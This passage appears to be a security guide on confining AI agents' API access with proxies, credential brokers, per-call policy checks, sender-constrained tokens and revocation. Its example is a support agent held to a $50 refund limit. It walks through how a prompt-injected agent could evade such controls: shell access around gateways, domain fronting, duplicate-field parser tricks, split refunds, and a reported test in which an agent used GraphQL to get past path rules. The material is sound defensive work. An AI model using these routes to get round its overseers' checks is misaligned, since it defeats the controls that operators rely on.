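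Some developers think the ban goes too far. peteski22 (2025), in *MCP's Identity Crisis*, argued for *validated passthrough*, which means checking the incoming token and then forwarding it, as API gateways do. The post quotes a collaborator on the protocol who conceded that companies "would find it hard to implement an extra OAuth layer". Checking the token deals with stolen and misdirected tokens, but the agent can still go around the gateway unless the API refuses calls from elsewhere. For example, AWS's managed MCP servers use AWS signatures instead of OAuth tokens, but the caller's own permissions carry through to the target service, so an agent with a shell can bypass the servers.

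The audience rules don't always apply, because authorization is optional in MCP. Even with authorization, the binding works only if the authorization server supports it, although clients must send the parameter either way. The rules also aren't meant for local servers that communicate through standard input and output. Those servers get credentials from their environment, so an agent whose shell can read that environment can read the credentials too.

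### Having the target accept calls only from the proxy

The target API can also check where a call comes from. *Protecting against compromised API keys*, from the payments company Stripe, recommends restricting a key to specific IP addresses so that a thief can't use it elsewhere. Stripe offers this setting for both full-rights and restricted keys. If the shop's payments provider had the same setting, the shop could restrict its key to the proxy's IP address. The provider would then reject any call that bypassed the proxy, even if the sandbox held a copy of the real key.

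This works only if the sandbox and the proxy have different outgoing IP addresses. Many networks send all their outgoing traffic from one shared address, in which case the payments provider couldn't tell a direct call from one that went through the proxy. It would still reject calls from someone using a stolen token outside the network.

Cloud providers can make finer distinctions. AWS describes a *network perimeter*, a policy that refuses valid credentials if the request comes from an unexpected network. If the shop kept its invoices at AWS, it could attach a rule like this to the agent's role:

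```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEqualsIfExists": { "aws:SourceVpce": "PROXY_ENDPOINT" },
    "BoolIfExists": { "aws:ViaAWSService": "false" }
  }
}
```

An endpoint here is a private connection from the shop's cloud network to AWS. AWS denies any request that didn't come through the proxy's endpoint, unless an AWS service made it on the caller's behalf. AWS's own examples accept requests from the office network or through any endpoint that belongs to the company. That keeps outsiders away, but it would also accept requests from a sandbox inside the company's network. To force calls through the proxy, the shop has to name one endpoint and make sure the sandbox can't use it.

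The second condition is needed because AWS services often act for a user from AWS's own network, and a rule without it could break them. Companies may also need exceptions for partners and for jobs such as copying files between buckets, but every exception is a possible way around the proxy. AWS advises companies to apply the rule only to the identities most open to misuse, because a broader restriction can stop other services from working. A role meant only for an agent's proxy is a good candidate, since it should need few exceptions.

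A policy can also check the label that AWS's managed MCP servers add, which callers can't forge. Such a policy is easy to get wrong. In March, AWS published one meant to allow actions on its Kubernetes service only through one MCP server. It denied every request whose label didn't name that server, including direct calls, which have no label. AWS's later version applies the denial only to requests that came through some managed MCP server, so it no longer blocks a direct call that another policy allows. This leaves human developers free to work, but it also lets through an agent that uses their role from a shell.

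Companies that run their own MCP servers have to add such labels themselves, as tags on the temporary credentials. AWS notes that whoever requests the credentials sets the tags. A company can therefore trust the tags only if the agent can't request the credentials itself.

### Reading encrypted requests

Passing every call through the proxy achieves little if the proxy can't read the calls. Most APIs use HTTPS, which encrypts requests with a protocol called TLS. A program that uses an ordinary proxy first asks it for a connection to a host:

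```
CONNECT api.payments.example:443 HTTP/1.1
```

The proxy can refuse to connect to the host. If it allows the connection, it relays encrypted data without seeing the contents, so it can't distinguish a $45 refund from a $4,500 one.

A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't be sure which host a program is reaching. Claude Code's built-in proxy works this way by default, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might use *domain fronting*. The program names an allowed host when it connects, then requests a different site inside the encrypted connection. This can work if the same hosting network serves both sites.

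To read a request, the proxy has to terminate the program's TLS connection at the proxy, as iron-proxy does. An API normally proves its identity with a certificate signed by an authority that the program trusts. The proxy can stand in for the API because the sandbox also trusts the proxy's own authority. The program then can't check the API's real certificate, so the proxy has to check it when it connects to the API. The proxy also decrypts the response and re-encrypts it for the program.

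Programs look for trusted certificate authorities in different places, so getting all of them to trust the proxy's authority takes some work. The small open-source sandbox deer sets separate environment variables for Node.js and git, plus a more general one. A program that uses none of these variables may reject the proxy's certificate.

Programs that accept only one particular certificate for a site are harder to intercept. This practice, called *certificate pinning*, is meant to prevent this kind of interception, so trusting the proxy's certificate authority doesn't help. The shop can either stop using the program or let the proxy pass that host's traffic through unread, checking only the host name.

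The proxy also reads everything the agent sends and receives, including passwords and customer data unrelated to its rules, so the shop must be able to trust whoever runs it. Pluto found that Anthropic decrypts all outgoing TLS traffic from Managed Agents, so Anthropic can see any token that a customer writes directly into a request.

A proxy can read a request without checking it against any rules. Claude Code's experimental setting for decrypting traffic, for example, is meant for substituting credentials and adds no content rules. A company that wants to enforce a refund limit has to supply its own proxy. Claude Code's lists of allowed and denied hosts then don't apply to traffic sent to the company's proxy, so that proxy must enforce them too.

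### Checking in the harness or in the network

The harness can also check a call before anything runs. If the agent uses a refund tool, the harness receives the customer and the amount as separate, unencrypted arguments. It also has access to the conversation and can prompt Maya to approve the refund.

The harness gets much less information when the agent runs a script. The command `python refund.py` doesn't include the refund amount, and the script may start other programs. In Claude Code's settings, a programmer can list `docker *` as a command that runs outside the sandbox, but the entry doesn't match a script that calls docker, or even `/usr/local/bin/docker`. This mismatch is harmless because the command stays in the sandbox. But if a rule that forbids a command matched text in the same way, a script could get past it.

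A barrier in the operating system or network also covers child processes, the programs that a command starts. If the agent installs a package and its setup script tries to contact a server, the request still has to go through the proxy, even though it was not visible to the model or the harness. But the proxy has less information about why the agent made the call. It receives the call to refund $45 to customer A but not the complaint that led to it. It also can't detect anything that happens entirely inside the sandbox, such as deleting a local file.

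AWS recommends that agents use MCP servers instead of direct access where possible, and suggests removing the shell from agents that don't need it. This closes the gap, but it also removes the direct access that let Bechard and colleagues' terminal agents complete far more tasks. If the agent keeps its shell, the proxy has to enforce the $50 limit so that it applies to every program. The harness can still add checks that depend on the conversation.

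### When the credential or the policy check is missing

When a proxy can't find a credential or reach the service that makes its policy decisions, it can *fail open* (send the request anyway) or *fail closed* (block it).

E2B, a company that hosts sandboxes for agents, has a proxy that fails open when a credential is missing. According to E2B, if someone at the shop misspells the name of the stored payments key, the proxy still forwards the refund request, but without an `Authorization` header. It removes any `Authorization` header that the agent's code supplied and never sends the unresolved reference to the key. The payments API would refuse the request, so no money would move and no key would leak.

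The rest of the request still reaches the API, including any customer data in the body. This matters more when the API accepts anonymous requests, because a search service, for example, might return only public records, which the agent could mistake for the complete results. The failure is also hard to diagnose, because E2B passes on the API's response without adding an error about the missing secret. The agent may decide the key is wrong and waste time looking for another. E2B's rules for adding credentials also don't restrict where the sandbox can connect, so the shop has to configure that separately.

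LangSmith's proxy can get credentials from a service that the customer runs. If that service returns an error or a malformed response, the proxy fails closed by rejecting the agent's request. The proxy caches credentials for a set time, so a brief outage need not interrupt every call.

A missing policy check is more dangerous than a missing credential because it lets the agent do more than before, not less. If the service that enforces the $50 limit goes down and the proxy keeps adding the real payments key, the $4,500 refund goes through. An attacker might even overload the service on purpose. The proxy should therefore block refunds until the service is back, even though an outage will then stop legitimate refunds too.

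Some of Claude Code's defaults favor convenience. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless `failIfUnavailable` is on. It can also hide the secret part of a credentials file from sandboxed commands, using a search pattern that the programmer supplies. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux by default shows a warning and leaves the whole file readable. These defaults may suit a programmer who is watching the screen, but a company that runs agents unattended should change both.

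## What can the proxy check on each call?

The proxy can check every detail of a request against a rule, including details that a token's scope can't express, such as the amount of a refund.

Stripe, like many payments companies, makes the $50 limit slightly harder to check than it sounds. According to Stripe's *Create a refund*, the request identifies a charge instead of a customer, and it gives the amount in the smallest unit of the currency, so $40 is 4000. If the shop's provider works the same way, the agent would ask for a $40 refund like this:

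```
POST /refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: api.payments.example
Authorization: Bearer proxy-token-4e81...
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

charge=ch_A1107&amount=4000
```

The string after "Bearer" is a placeholder that the broker created for this task. The broker also gave the proxy a list of the charges the agent may refund (here only `ch_A1107`) and a $50 limit on the total refunded. The proxy needs the list because nothing in the request shows that the charge belongs to customer A.

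### A $40 refund, step by step

The shop's policy might look like this in pseudocode:

```
allow the request if all of these hold:
    the token belongs to a task that hasn't expired
    host is api.payments.example
    method is POST and path is /refunds
    the body has exactly two fields, charge and amount
    charge is in task.charges
    amount is a whole number from 1 to 5000      # cents
    task.refunded + amount <= 5000
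otherwise refuse
```

The proxy handles the request in this order:

1. It looks up the placeholder and finds a current task that Maya started for the support agent.
2. It parses the request into a method, a host, a path and a set of fields.
3. It compares these with the policy. The host, method and path match, the charge is on the list, and 4000 is less than 5000.
4. It adds 4000 to the task's total, which was zero, and confirms that the total is still within the limit.
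5. It replaces the placeholder with the real payments key.
6. It forwards the request to the payments API and returns the response to the agent.
7. It records the task, the request, the decision and the provider's answer.

If the agent asks for $400 instead, the body contains `amount=40000`. The first two steps go as before, but the proxy refuses the request at step 3 because 40000 is more than 5000. It doesn't change the total, use the key or send anything to the provider, but it does record the refusal. NVIDIA's OpenShell, for example, logs a refused request's method and path, the policy that applied and the reason.

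A misled agent could try ten refunds of $40 instead, since Stripe allows repeated partial refunds up to the full charge. Each one would pass step 3, but the second would fail at step 4. The proxy has to check and update the total in a single operation before it forwards anything. If it updated the total only after the provider responded, two simultaneous requests could both pass. If the connection breaks before the response arrives, the refund may still have gone through, so the proxy should keep the amount in the total until someone checks.

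The rule about fields prevents less obvious mistakes. Stripe's `amount` is optional, and Wix's *Create Refund* states that a request without an amount refunds the full charge. A policy that only refused amounts over 5000 could therefore let the agent refund a $400 charge by leaving the amount out. Extra fields can also do harm. If the agent sets Stripe's `reason` field to `fraudulent`, Stripe adds the customer's card and email address to the shop's block lists. A $40 refund with that reason is within the limit but could stop customer A from buying anything else.

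Cedar, a policy language from AWS, also refuses by default whatever the policy doesn't explicitly allow, and one matching `forbid` rule overrides any number of `permit` rules. The sample policy in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to let a user named John make refunds of $500 or less, but its condition is `amount < 500`, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. Wrongly refusing a refund is harmless here, but the mistake shows why the shop should test its policy with $49.99, $50.00 and $50.01.

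The proxy should refuse the $400 request and give a reason, so the agent can pass the case to Maya. If the proxy instead changed the amount to $50 and forwarded the request, the agent might tell customer A to expect $400. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a proxy that can alter requests as well as refuse them, and it sets stricter conditions for altering writes because a change can alter what the request means to the service.

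### Sending exactly what the proxy checked

The proxy parses the request at step 2, and the payments API parses it again with different software. Suppose the agent sends this body:

```
charge=ch_A1107&amount=4000&amount=40000
```

Some parsers keep the first value of a repeated field, and others keep the last. If a request lists the amount as $40 and then again as $400, a proxy that keeps the first value approves $40, and a provider that keeps the last pays $400. Paths can cause the same problem, because one program may resolve `..` or decode `%2F` where another doesn't. Any such difference defeats the check, however strict the limit is.

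The proxy should convert each request to one fixed form and refuse any that doesn't fit, such as a request with a repeated field. It should then check the values, write a new request body from them, and discard the agent's original text.

If one program approves requests and another carries them out, the second must also check that each approval matches the request it is about to carry out. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system that does this with a hash. In its example, three versions of an email request have their fields in different orders, and one has a stray space and an empty extra field. The system converts all three to the same bytes and hashes them. It decides whether to approve that standard form, and the approval it signs includes the hash. The program that carries out the request accepts the approval only for an action with the same hash, so an agent couldn't use an approval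 for a $40 refund to issue a $400 one.

Fatmi tested this on a single computer. None of 10,000 attempts to reuse an approval for a different action succeeded, and the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds. The paper also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, where coverage is the share of attempts that didn't run without a valid approval. Taken literally, this means about 7 in 10,000 attempts did run without one, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. Fatmi attributes the shortfall in coverage to injected faults and malformed requests.

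Converting requests to a fixed form can also go too far. Removing a trailing space is harmless in most emails, but it changes a password. Fatmi's system treats requests with the same hash as one action. When 64 workers requested an action a million times, the system carried it out only once. This helps when an SDK retries a refund after a timeout. But if the shop owed customer A two $40 refunds on the same charge, the system would treat the second as a repeat of the first unless each request had its own identifier.

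The fixed form also becomes outdated when the provider changes its API. *SchemaCaps* (2026) addresses this for local MCP tools. Its proxy keeps each tool bound to its description from before a change and checks arguments against that description. If a change to the description breaks the operator's chosen rule, the proxy hides the tool from the model and refuses calls to it. Checking added 0.47 milliseconds to each call. Evaluating a changed tool took a median of 22 milliseconds and at worst 10.5 seconds, but the proxy does this only once per change.

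### Dividing a rule between the cloud and the proxy

*Sovereign Execution Broker* has the cloud provider enforce as much of each rule as it can and leaves the rest to a proxy.

In the main example, an agent needs to open port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, to the address range `10.0.0.0/16`, which covers 65,536 internal addresses. The cloud's policy limits the temporary credential to adding inbound rules to one firewall group, but it may be unable to restrict the port or the addresses. If so, the agent could use the credential to open the remote login port to the whole internet. The proxy prevents this by reading the request and forwarding it only if the port and address range match the approved values.

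The approval comes from a separate system, which signs a certificate for one specific change. Before creating a credential, the broker checks that:

- the signature is valid and the certificate is current;
- the request matches the certificate;
- nobody has used the certificate before;
- the firewall hasn't changed too much since the approval.

If neither the cloud nor the proxy can enforce some part of the approved change, the broker doesn't create a credential. This is a good rule for any broker, since it produces a visible refusal instead of a credential whose limits aren't fully enforced.

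*Sovereign Execution Broker* tested nine kinds of attack and failure, with 1,000 cases of each. They included forged approvals, reused certificates and requests with the wrong port or addresses. The broker stopped every unauthorized change. Its designers had built it to catch these faults, so the result shows that the checks work as intended but provides little evidence about attacks nobody anticipated. The broker also can't check whether an approved change is a good idea, and will carry out a harmful one if the approval system signs it.

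The checks added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, and 136.9 milliseconds to a firewall change at AWS. Inspecting the request took very little of this time. At AWS, checking the signature and comparing the request with the certificate took 0.28 milliseconds, while looking up the firewall's current state took 85.3 and creating the credential took 46.7. The shop's refund check would need neither of these slow steps, because the proxy already holds the payments key and the running total. AWS also began to reject requests for new credentials when the broker handled more than about 240 changes per second, far more than most agents would need.

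### Keeping the policy off the agent's machine

An agent that can edit its own policy file can remove the $50 limit. *aiAuthZ* therefore keeps the policy, the API keys and the log on a separate machine, for which the agent has no credentials.

On each call, its gateway checks whether the user's role may use the tool, then whether arguments such as the file path, web address, recipient or size are acceptable, and finally whether the tool has reached its quota. Refused calls don't count toward the quota, so an attacker can't use it up with bad requests. The quota limits the number of calls but not the amount of money, so an agent allowed ten refunds an hour could still pay out $500 an hour in $50 refunds. The shop would also need to keep its own running total of refunds.

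The gateway also requires users to sign their messages, and each of the agent's calls must refer to the latest signed message. Text in an invoice that claims to come from the shop's owner therefore doesn't give the agent the owner's rights. Signing doesn't help if the invoice misleads the agent while it is working for Maya, because the call then comes from Maya's session. In that case, only the limits on arguments and the quota still apply.

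*aiAuthZ* tried eight attacks on 15 models. The models that faced all eight refused between 38% and 100% of them. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded. The paper acknowledges that this follows directly from the policy, which denied the caller every tool the attacks required.

A second test, with the banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, gives a better idea of the trade-off. The policy allowed payments only to known payees, and the gateway blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker. But no attack achieved its goal without the gateway either. With the gateway, the two models completed 80% of ordinary tasks, down from 100%, because the policy blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The test had only 20 combinations of task and attack per condition, so it can't show how the policy would perform against stronger attacks.

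The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide, not counting the time to reach it over the network. Its main weakness is that an agent may be able to bypass it. When two agent runtimes kept their own shell, file and web tools, the model used those for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

### Claude Code's git proxy

When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, it works in a virtual machine with a copy of the user's code. Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credentials on its own servers and never sends them to that machine. Git there uses a scoped credential that works only at a proxy, which verifies it and replaces it with the real GitHub token.

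Besides swapping the credentials, the proxy can check which branches and tags a git push will change, because the push starts with a list of them. As an example at the 2025 launch, Anthropic said the proxy confirmed that the agent was pushing only to the configured branch before attaching the token. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still described such a limit in July 2026.

The proxy no longer has that limit. As of November 2026, Anthropic says the proxy rejects attempts to delete a branch or to push anything other than a branch, such as a tag, but "doesn't limit which branches a push can update". Anthropic tells users to set that limit with GitHub's branch rules. A misled agent could therefore push to a project's main branch if the owner hasn't protected it.

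Rules at GitHub also apply to pushes that don't go through the proxy. But somebody has to set them up for each project, and a user who remembers the launch post may assume that the proxy still enforces the same restrictions. The proxy does still restrict GitHub API requests to the repositories that the user attached to the session.

### What checking every call costs at PayPal

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that PayPal built on Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy. PayPal's developers and applications use the gateway to reach AI models from many vendors. It governs only calls to models, and PayPal has a separate system for agents' tools. The problem is similar, though, because thousands of callers need access that depends on a few powerful vendor keys. In September 2026, the gateway served more than 12,000 developers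 and handled about 200 billion model tokens a day.

Callers to the main API of PayPal's gateway never hold a vendor key. A developer uses a personal token linked to their corporate identity, and a business application uses a credential registered to that application. A platform acting for a signed-in employee gets a signed, short-lived token that names both the employee and the platform. The gateway checks the internal credential and the caller's permissions, then obtains the vendor credential and adds it to the request. A leaked configuration file therefore exposes only a credential that PayPal controls.

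In a benchmark, the gateway added a median delay of 4 milliseconds, and 11 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, while handling more than 2,200 requests per second on two small servers. The delay in production may be longer, because the test used a simulated vendor and all the simulated users shared one credential, which let the gateway authenticate them from memory. The figures also leave out response processing.

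Part of this speed comes from how PayPal divided the work. A separate service does the checks that require lookups, such as who the caller is and how much they've spent. Code inside the proxy translates between vendors' formats, so a streamed response doesn't wait for another service each time a piece arrives. The separate service needs the whole request before it can decide, because the model's name is in the body. The shop's proxy would also have to wait for the body, because the refund amount is there.

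The gateway therefore approves a request in one format and sends it in another, so what the vendor receives could differ from what the gateway checked. PayPal reduces this risk with a shared specification for the two programs and tests that fail if either program departs from it. The gateway also counts any fields that the translator doesn't recognize. These measures catch accidental mismatches, but they're weaker than checking the final request.

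Budgets are harder to enforce for model calls than for refunds. The gateway can determine the cost of a call only when the response ends, so it checks the budget before the call and adds the cost afterward. Several simultaneous calls could therefore exceed the budget together. The amount of a refund is available in advance, so the shop's proxy can count it before forwarding the request.

Sasidharan and colleagues also describe several operating problems:

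- The gateway originally put its usage records in a queue in memory and silently lost some when the queue filled up or a caller disconnected early. PayPal now writes these records through Envoy's own access log.
- Envoy discarded the information about who had made each call until engineers listed it as data to keep. Only a test of the complete system revealed this.
- Some customers' voice calls last 30 minutes, and restarting a proxy would cut them off. A proxy that is shutting down now accepts no new calls and waits up to an hour for existing ones to finish.

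The lost records matter most for a payments proxy, because the shop would use its log to find out what a misled agent had done. PayPal also introduces new rules in "shadow mode", where the gateway records what a rule would have blocked but lets the request through. The shop could do the same to find out how many legitimate refunds a new limit would stop.

### When one address serves every operation

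The refund policy can recognize a refund by the request's path. This doesn't work for GraphQL, a query language for APIs. Programs usually send every GraphQL request to the same address and describe the operation in the body, so a rule based on paths can't distinguish reading data from changing it.

*Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* describes a security test of Haulos's sandbox, Airut. Airut's proxy used path rules to restrict an agent to certain GitHub repositories, but it allowed all GraphQL requests because GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, relies on them. In the test, Claude used GraphQL to create an issue (a public discussion entry) in a repository that the path rules blocked. The token's own limits didn't prevent this because GitHub lets any signed-in user open issues in public repositories. A misled agent could publish private data the same way.

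Haulos changed the proxy to read each GraphQL request, identify the repositories it refers to and allow only approved operations. This keeps `gh` working but requires GitHub-specific code, and Haulos warns that more code in the proxy means more potential bugs. Anthropic's simpler solution for Claude Code is to refuse all GraphQL requests to GitHub. Common commands such as `gh pr` and `gh issue` then fail, so the agent has to use GitHub's REST API and can't use features that GitHub offers only through GraphQL. For a team that needs just a few operations, refusing GraphQL is probably the better choice.

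Databases have the same problem, because a program sends all its SQL commands over one connection. `SELECT` normally reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data, so a proxy that allows only commands beginning with `SELECT` can still let changes through. Connecting with a database account that can only read the necessary tables is usually safer.

Some APIs also accept batches, where a single request contains many operations. The proxy has to unpack the batch, check every operation and add up the amounts. If one operation breaks a rule, the proxy should refuse the whole batch, because forwarding only the rest could leave a job half done. It should also refuse any request whose body it can't read, for example because the agent's program encrypted the body.

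In all these cases, somebody has to tell the proxy what each operation does. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* notes that its proxy can control only what a connector presents as structured data, so each operation needs a description of its action, target and arguments. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the proxy may allow something it should have blocked if a description omits an effect, and may block legitimate work if the description includes an effect the operation can't have.

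### Effects that no single request reveals

A proxy may lack the information to judge a request even when it can read all of it. For the $40 refund, it can confirm that the charge is on the task's list and that the amount is within the limit, but it can't determine from the request whether the shop charged customer A twice. If customer A is lying and the agent believes the story, the agent's request looks the same as one for a real double charge.

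Other requests have effects later and elsewhere. Haulos gives the example of GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs. An agent allowed to push code can change what those jobs do, but the proxy may see only a permitted push. The jobs run outside the agent's sandbox, with access to the internet and to the project's secrets, so Haulos had to build a second sandbox for them.

Calls that are each acceptable can still cause harm in combination, which *aiAuthZ* lists as one of its limitations. A running total helps when the harm is a sum of money. Some rules can also depend on earlier calls, such as an example policy from AWS that allows a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent looked up within the past hour. The design in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* also includes rules about sequences and totals, but the released software doesn't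 run them yet.

Even a correct total can cover too short a period. If customer A files ten complaints about different charges, the broker may create ten tasks, each with a new $50 limit, and the agent could refund $500 without breaking the policy. To prevent this, the proxy also needs to keep a total for each customer after the tasks have ended.

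## What happens when a token is stolen, expires or must be revoked?

A stolen token lets a thief do whatever the agent could have done with it, for as long as it works. The shop can make the token expire quickly, tie it to a private key that the thief doesn't have, or revoke it.

### How many calls a short life allows

If a thief copies a bearer token at a random moment in its lifetime of *L* seconds, the token has *L*/2 seconds left on average. A thief who makes *r* calls per second can therefore make *r* × *L*/2 calls on average, or *r* × *L* if the token was new when copied.

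At 10 calls a second, a thief who steals the shop's fifteen-minute token as soon as it is issued can make 9,000 calls before it expires. If the theft happens at a random point in the token's life, the average is 4,500. If the thief has to go through the proxy, which allows 60 calls a minute, the maximum falls to 900. Without that rate limit, the shop would have to cut the token's life to 90 seconds to get the same maximum.

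The proxy must limit requests in a way that a thief can't get around by using several IP addresses. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway that controls agents' access to an application. Its reference software allows 240 requests a minute, or 3,600 in fifteen minutes, for each combination of key and IP address. A thief who sends requests from ten addresses would get ten times that allowance. The paper recommends further quotas, for example for each application, and the shop could set one for each task.

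The average of *L*/2 is also too low for agents. An agent usually opens the invoice soon after its task starts, so a prompt injection in that invoice would steal a nearly new token. If the attacker's code keeps running in the sandbox, it can also copy each replacement token.

Even a very short token lifetime does little against automated theft. If customer A has 24 invoices, a thief can download them all in 2.4 seconds. The token's scope limits the thief to those 24, but no practical lifetime would have protected them. Expiry works much better against slow leaks, such as a token that ends up in a log and is found the next day.

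### Tying the token to a key with DPoP

A *sender-constrained token* works only with proof that the sender holds a particular private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines a way to provide this proof with ordinary web requests.

The program that will use the token, here the harness, first generates a key pair. It signs a proof with the private key, and the broker attaches this proof to its request for the token. The authorization server checks the proof and adds a hash of the public key, called a *thumbprint*, to the token:

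```json
"cnf": { "jkt": "HASH_OF_PUBLIC_KEY" }
```

The harness then signs a new proof for every API request and sends it in a `DPoP` header next to the token. To read the November invoice, it would sign these claims:

```json
{
  "jti": "b7e241fa...",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://invoices.shop.example/customer-a/2026-11.pdf",
  "iat": 1796428860,
  "ath": "HASH_OF_ACCESS_TOKEN"
}
```

`htm` is the request's method and `htu` is its address. `iat` is when the harness made the proof, and `jti` is a unique identifier. `ath` ties the proof to one access token. The proof's own header contains the public key.

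The invoice server checks the signature with that public key, then checks that the key's hash matches the thumbprint in the token. It compares the method, address and token hash in the proof with the request, and refuses the request if the proof is too old. A thief who has only the token can't produce a valid proof.

A thief who also captures a proof can use it only for the same HTTP method and address, and only within the time window the server allows. Fett and colleagues recommend a window of seconds or minutes. The server can also store each `jti` and reject repeats, but this may be impractical if several machines serve one address and don't share their records.

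#### What the proof doesn't cover

The proof leaves out the request's body, its other headers and any query parameters, which are the part of an address after a question mark. A proof for a $40 refund is therefore also valid for a $400 refund, because both requests are a `POST` to `/refunds`. A proof for listing files with `?prefix=customer-a/` is also valid for a request with `?prefix=customer-b/`.

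Fett and colleagues left these parts out deliberately, because different programs may write the same request in slightly different ways, which would make signatures fail. They rely on TLS to stop outsiders from changing a request in transit, but that doesn't help when the agent's own code writes the body. A proof that the harness signs for `POST /refunds` doesn't cover the refund amount, so the proxy still has to enforce the $50 limit. A company can add signed fields to its proofs, but then the API has to check them.

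#### Servers that ignore the binding

An API that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept a DPoP-bound token as an ordinary bearer token, since software that reads JWTs normally ignores claims it doesn't recognize. The authorization server may also return a plain bearer token when the client asked for a bound one. The broker should therefore check that the response's token type is `DPoP`, and the shop should test whether the API rejects the token when it is sent without a proof.

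The DPoP standard forbids its use in the `Proxy-Authorization` header, where Tokenizer expects the client's password, but a proxy that decrypts traffic and stands in for the API can check a DPoP-bound token in the usual `Authorization` header. Most existing SDKs and command-line programs don't sign DPoP proofs, so a separate relay would have to add them.

### Tokens bound to a certificate

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) binds the token to the connection instead. In ordinary TLS only the server presents a certificate, but in *mutual TLS* the client also presents one and proves that it has the matching private key. The authorization server puts a hash of the client's certificate in the token, and the API accepts the token only over a connection that uses the same certificate.

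The client proves its identity once per connection, so it doesn't have to sign every request. TLS protects everything sent over that connection, including the body and the query parameters. The client can sign its own certificate, because the API needs to recognize the key but doesn't need anyone else to vouch for it.

The API must decide whether to request a client certificate before it can read the token, because the token arrives only after the connection is open. Providers are therefore likely to offer mutual TLS at a separate address. Replacing the certificate invalidates every token bound to it, so the client has to get new ones.

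A proxy that decrypts traffic breaks the binding between the agent and the API, because it doesn't have the private key for the agent's certificate. DPoP can still work through such a proxy if the proxy doesn't change the method or the address.

The shop can bind the token to the *proxy's* certificate, so that the API refuses it from anyone else, including the agent. This works like restricting a key to the proxy's IP address, but is still effective when the sandbox and the proxy share an address. The provider must support certificate-bound tokens, and the shop's payments provider, with its single key, does not.

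### The private key must stay out of the sandbox

If the private key is a file in the sandbox, a thief can copy it along with the token, and the binding gives no protection. The key should be in the harness or in another process that signs on request without revealing it.

This stops copying but not misuse. Fett and colleagues warn that code running inside the client can keep obtaining proofs while the client is online, even if the key can't be extracted from the hardware that stores it. The code can use the proofs there or send them, with the token, to another device. In the shop's case, a malicious package in the sandbox could request a signature from the harness just as the agent does.

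Such code could also stockpile proofs by requesting ones with future dates. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs proofs on a bank computer and later uses them at home, beyond the bank's controls. Each proof is tied to one access token, so the stockpile becomes useless when that token expires. To make it useless sooner, the server can require each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the server chose. The signing process should also set the time and address itself instead of copying them from the agent's request.

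The identity certificates that cloud systems issue to running programs have a similar limit. Otsuka and colleagues note that these certificates show which process is calling but don't guarantee what it will do next.

#### Agent Authenticator

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a hardware-backed design along these lines that adapts passkeys, the key pairs that phones and computers use in place of passwords. A person normally has to approve each use of a passkey with a touch or face scan, which doesn't work for an agent that makes hundreds of calls.

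The authenticator is a background program, separate from the agent, that keeps its keys in secure hardware such as a security chip. Each combination of agent and service has its own key. When the agent calls a service, the harness reads the service's identity from the live connection and passes it to the authenticator. The model can't choose which service a signature is for, so if instructions in an invoice send the agent to customer A's server, the agent has no usable key there.

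A person signs a *mandate* with their own passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and when its authority ends. The authenticator signs routine requests that fall within the mandate. For actions the mandate marks as risky, the authenticator sends a description to the person's phone, and their approval covers only that action. The service checks all this, then issues a short-lived access token bound to the agent's key with DPoP.

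Nobody has built the full design yet, so there are no measurements of its speed or security. Ganesan instead considered five real incidents and concluded that the design would have blocked three and contained two.

The hardware matters in only some of these incidents. In one of the contained incidents, a malicious post on GitHub led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. Either a mandate limited to certain repositories or a narrower token would have contained the damage. In one of the blocked incidents, a crafted title on a code change made agents leak secrets from their environment. A wrapped token would also have kept those secrets out of the environment.

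The case for hardware is stronger in the other two blocked incidents. Malicious versions of Nx, a software package, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The Shai-Hulud worm stole publishing tokens and used them to spread through more packages. If the stolen credentials had been keys that can't leave a machine, neither attacker could have used them elsewhere.

Malware on the same machine could still ask the authenticator for signatures. The authenticator refuses programs it didn't launch, but Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't certify which process made a request. An attacker with administrator rights could defeat the check. "Blocked" is therefore a reasonable expectation for stolen files, but less certain for malware that stays on the machine and imitates the agent.

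### Four ways to revoke a token

Sender-constraining also doesn't help if the token's rightful holder should no longer have access. Maya may leave the company, or the shop may notice that her agent is misbehaving. The token's signature remains valid either way. API Evangelist (2026) describes revocation as giving whatever checks the token newer information than the token contains.

**Waiting for the token to expire** requires no extra systems. It is often the shop's only option when the storage provider checks just the signature and dates of a self-contained token.

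**Asking the issuer on each call** is called *introspection*. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, defines the exchange. The API or the proxy sends the token to the authorization server, which replies with its current status. For a revoked token, the reply is just:

```json
{ "active": false }
```

This adds a round trip to every call, so many services would likely cache each answer for a while. Richer warns that a revoked token then keeps working until the cached answer expires. If answers are cached for 60 seconds, a thief making 10 calls a second could make another 600 calls.

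With **a revocation list**, the issuer publishes the identifiers of canceled tokens, and each server that checks tokens fetches the list regularly, as Fly.io's servers do. The list can stay short because the issuer can remove tokens once they expire.

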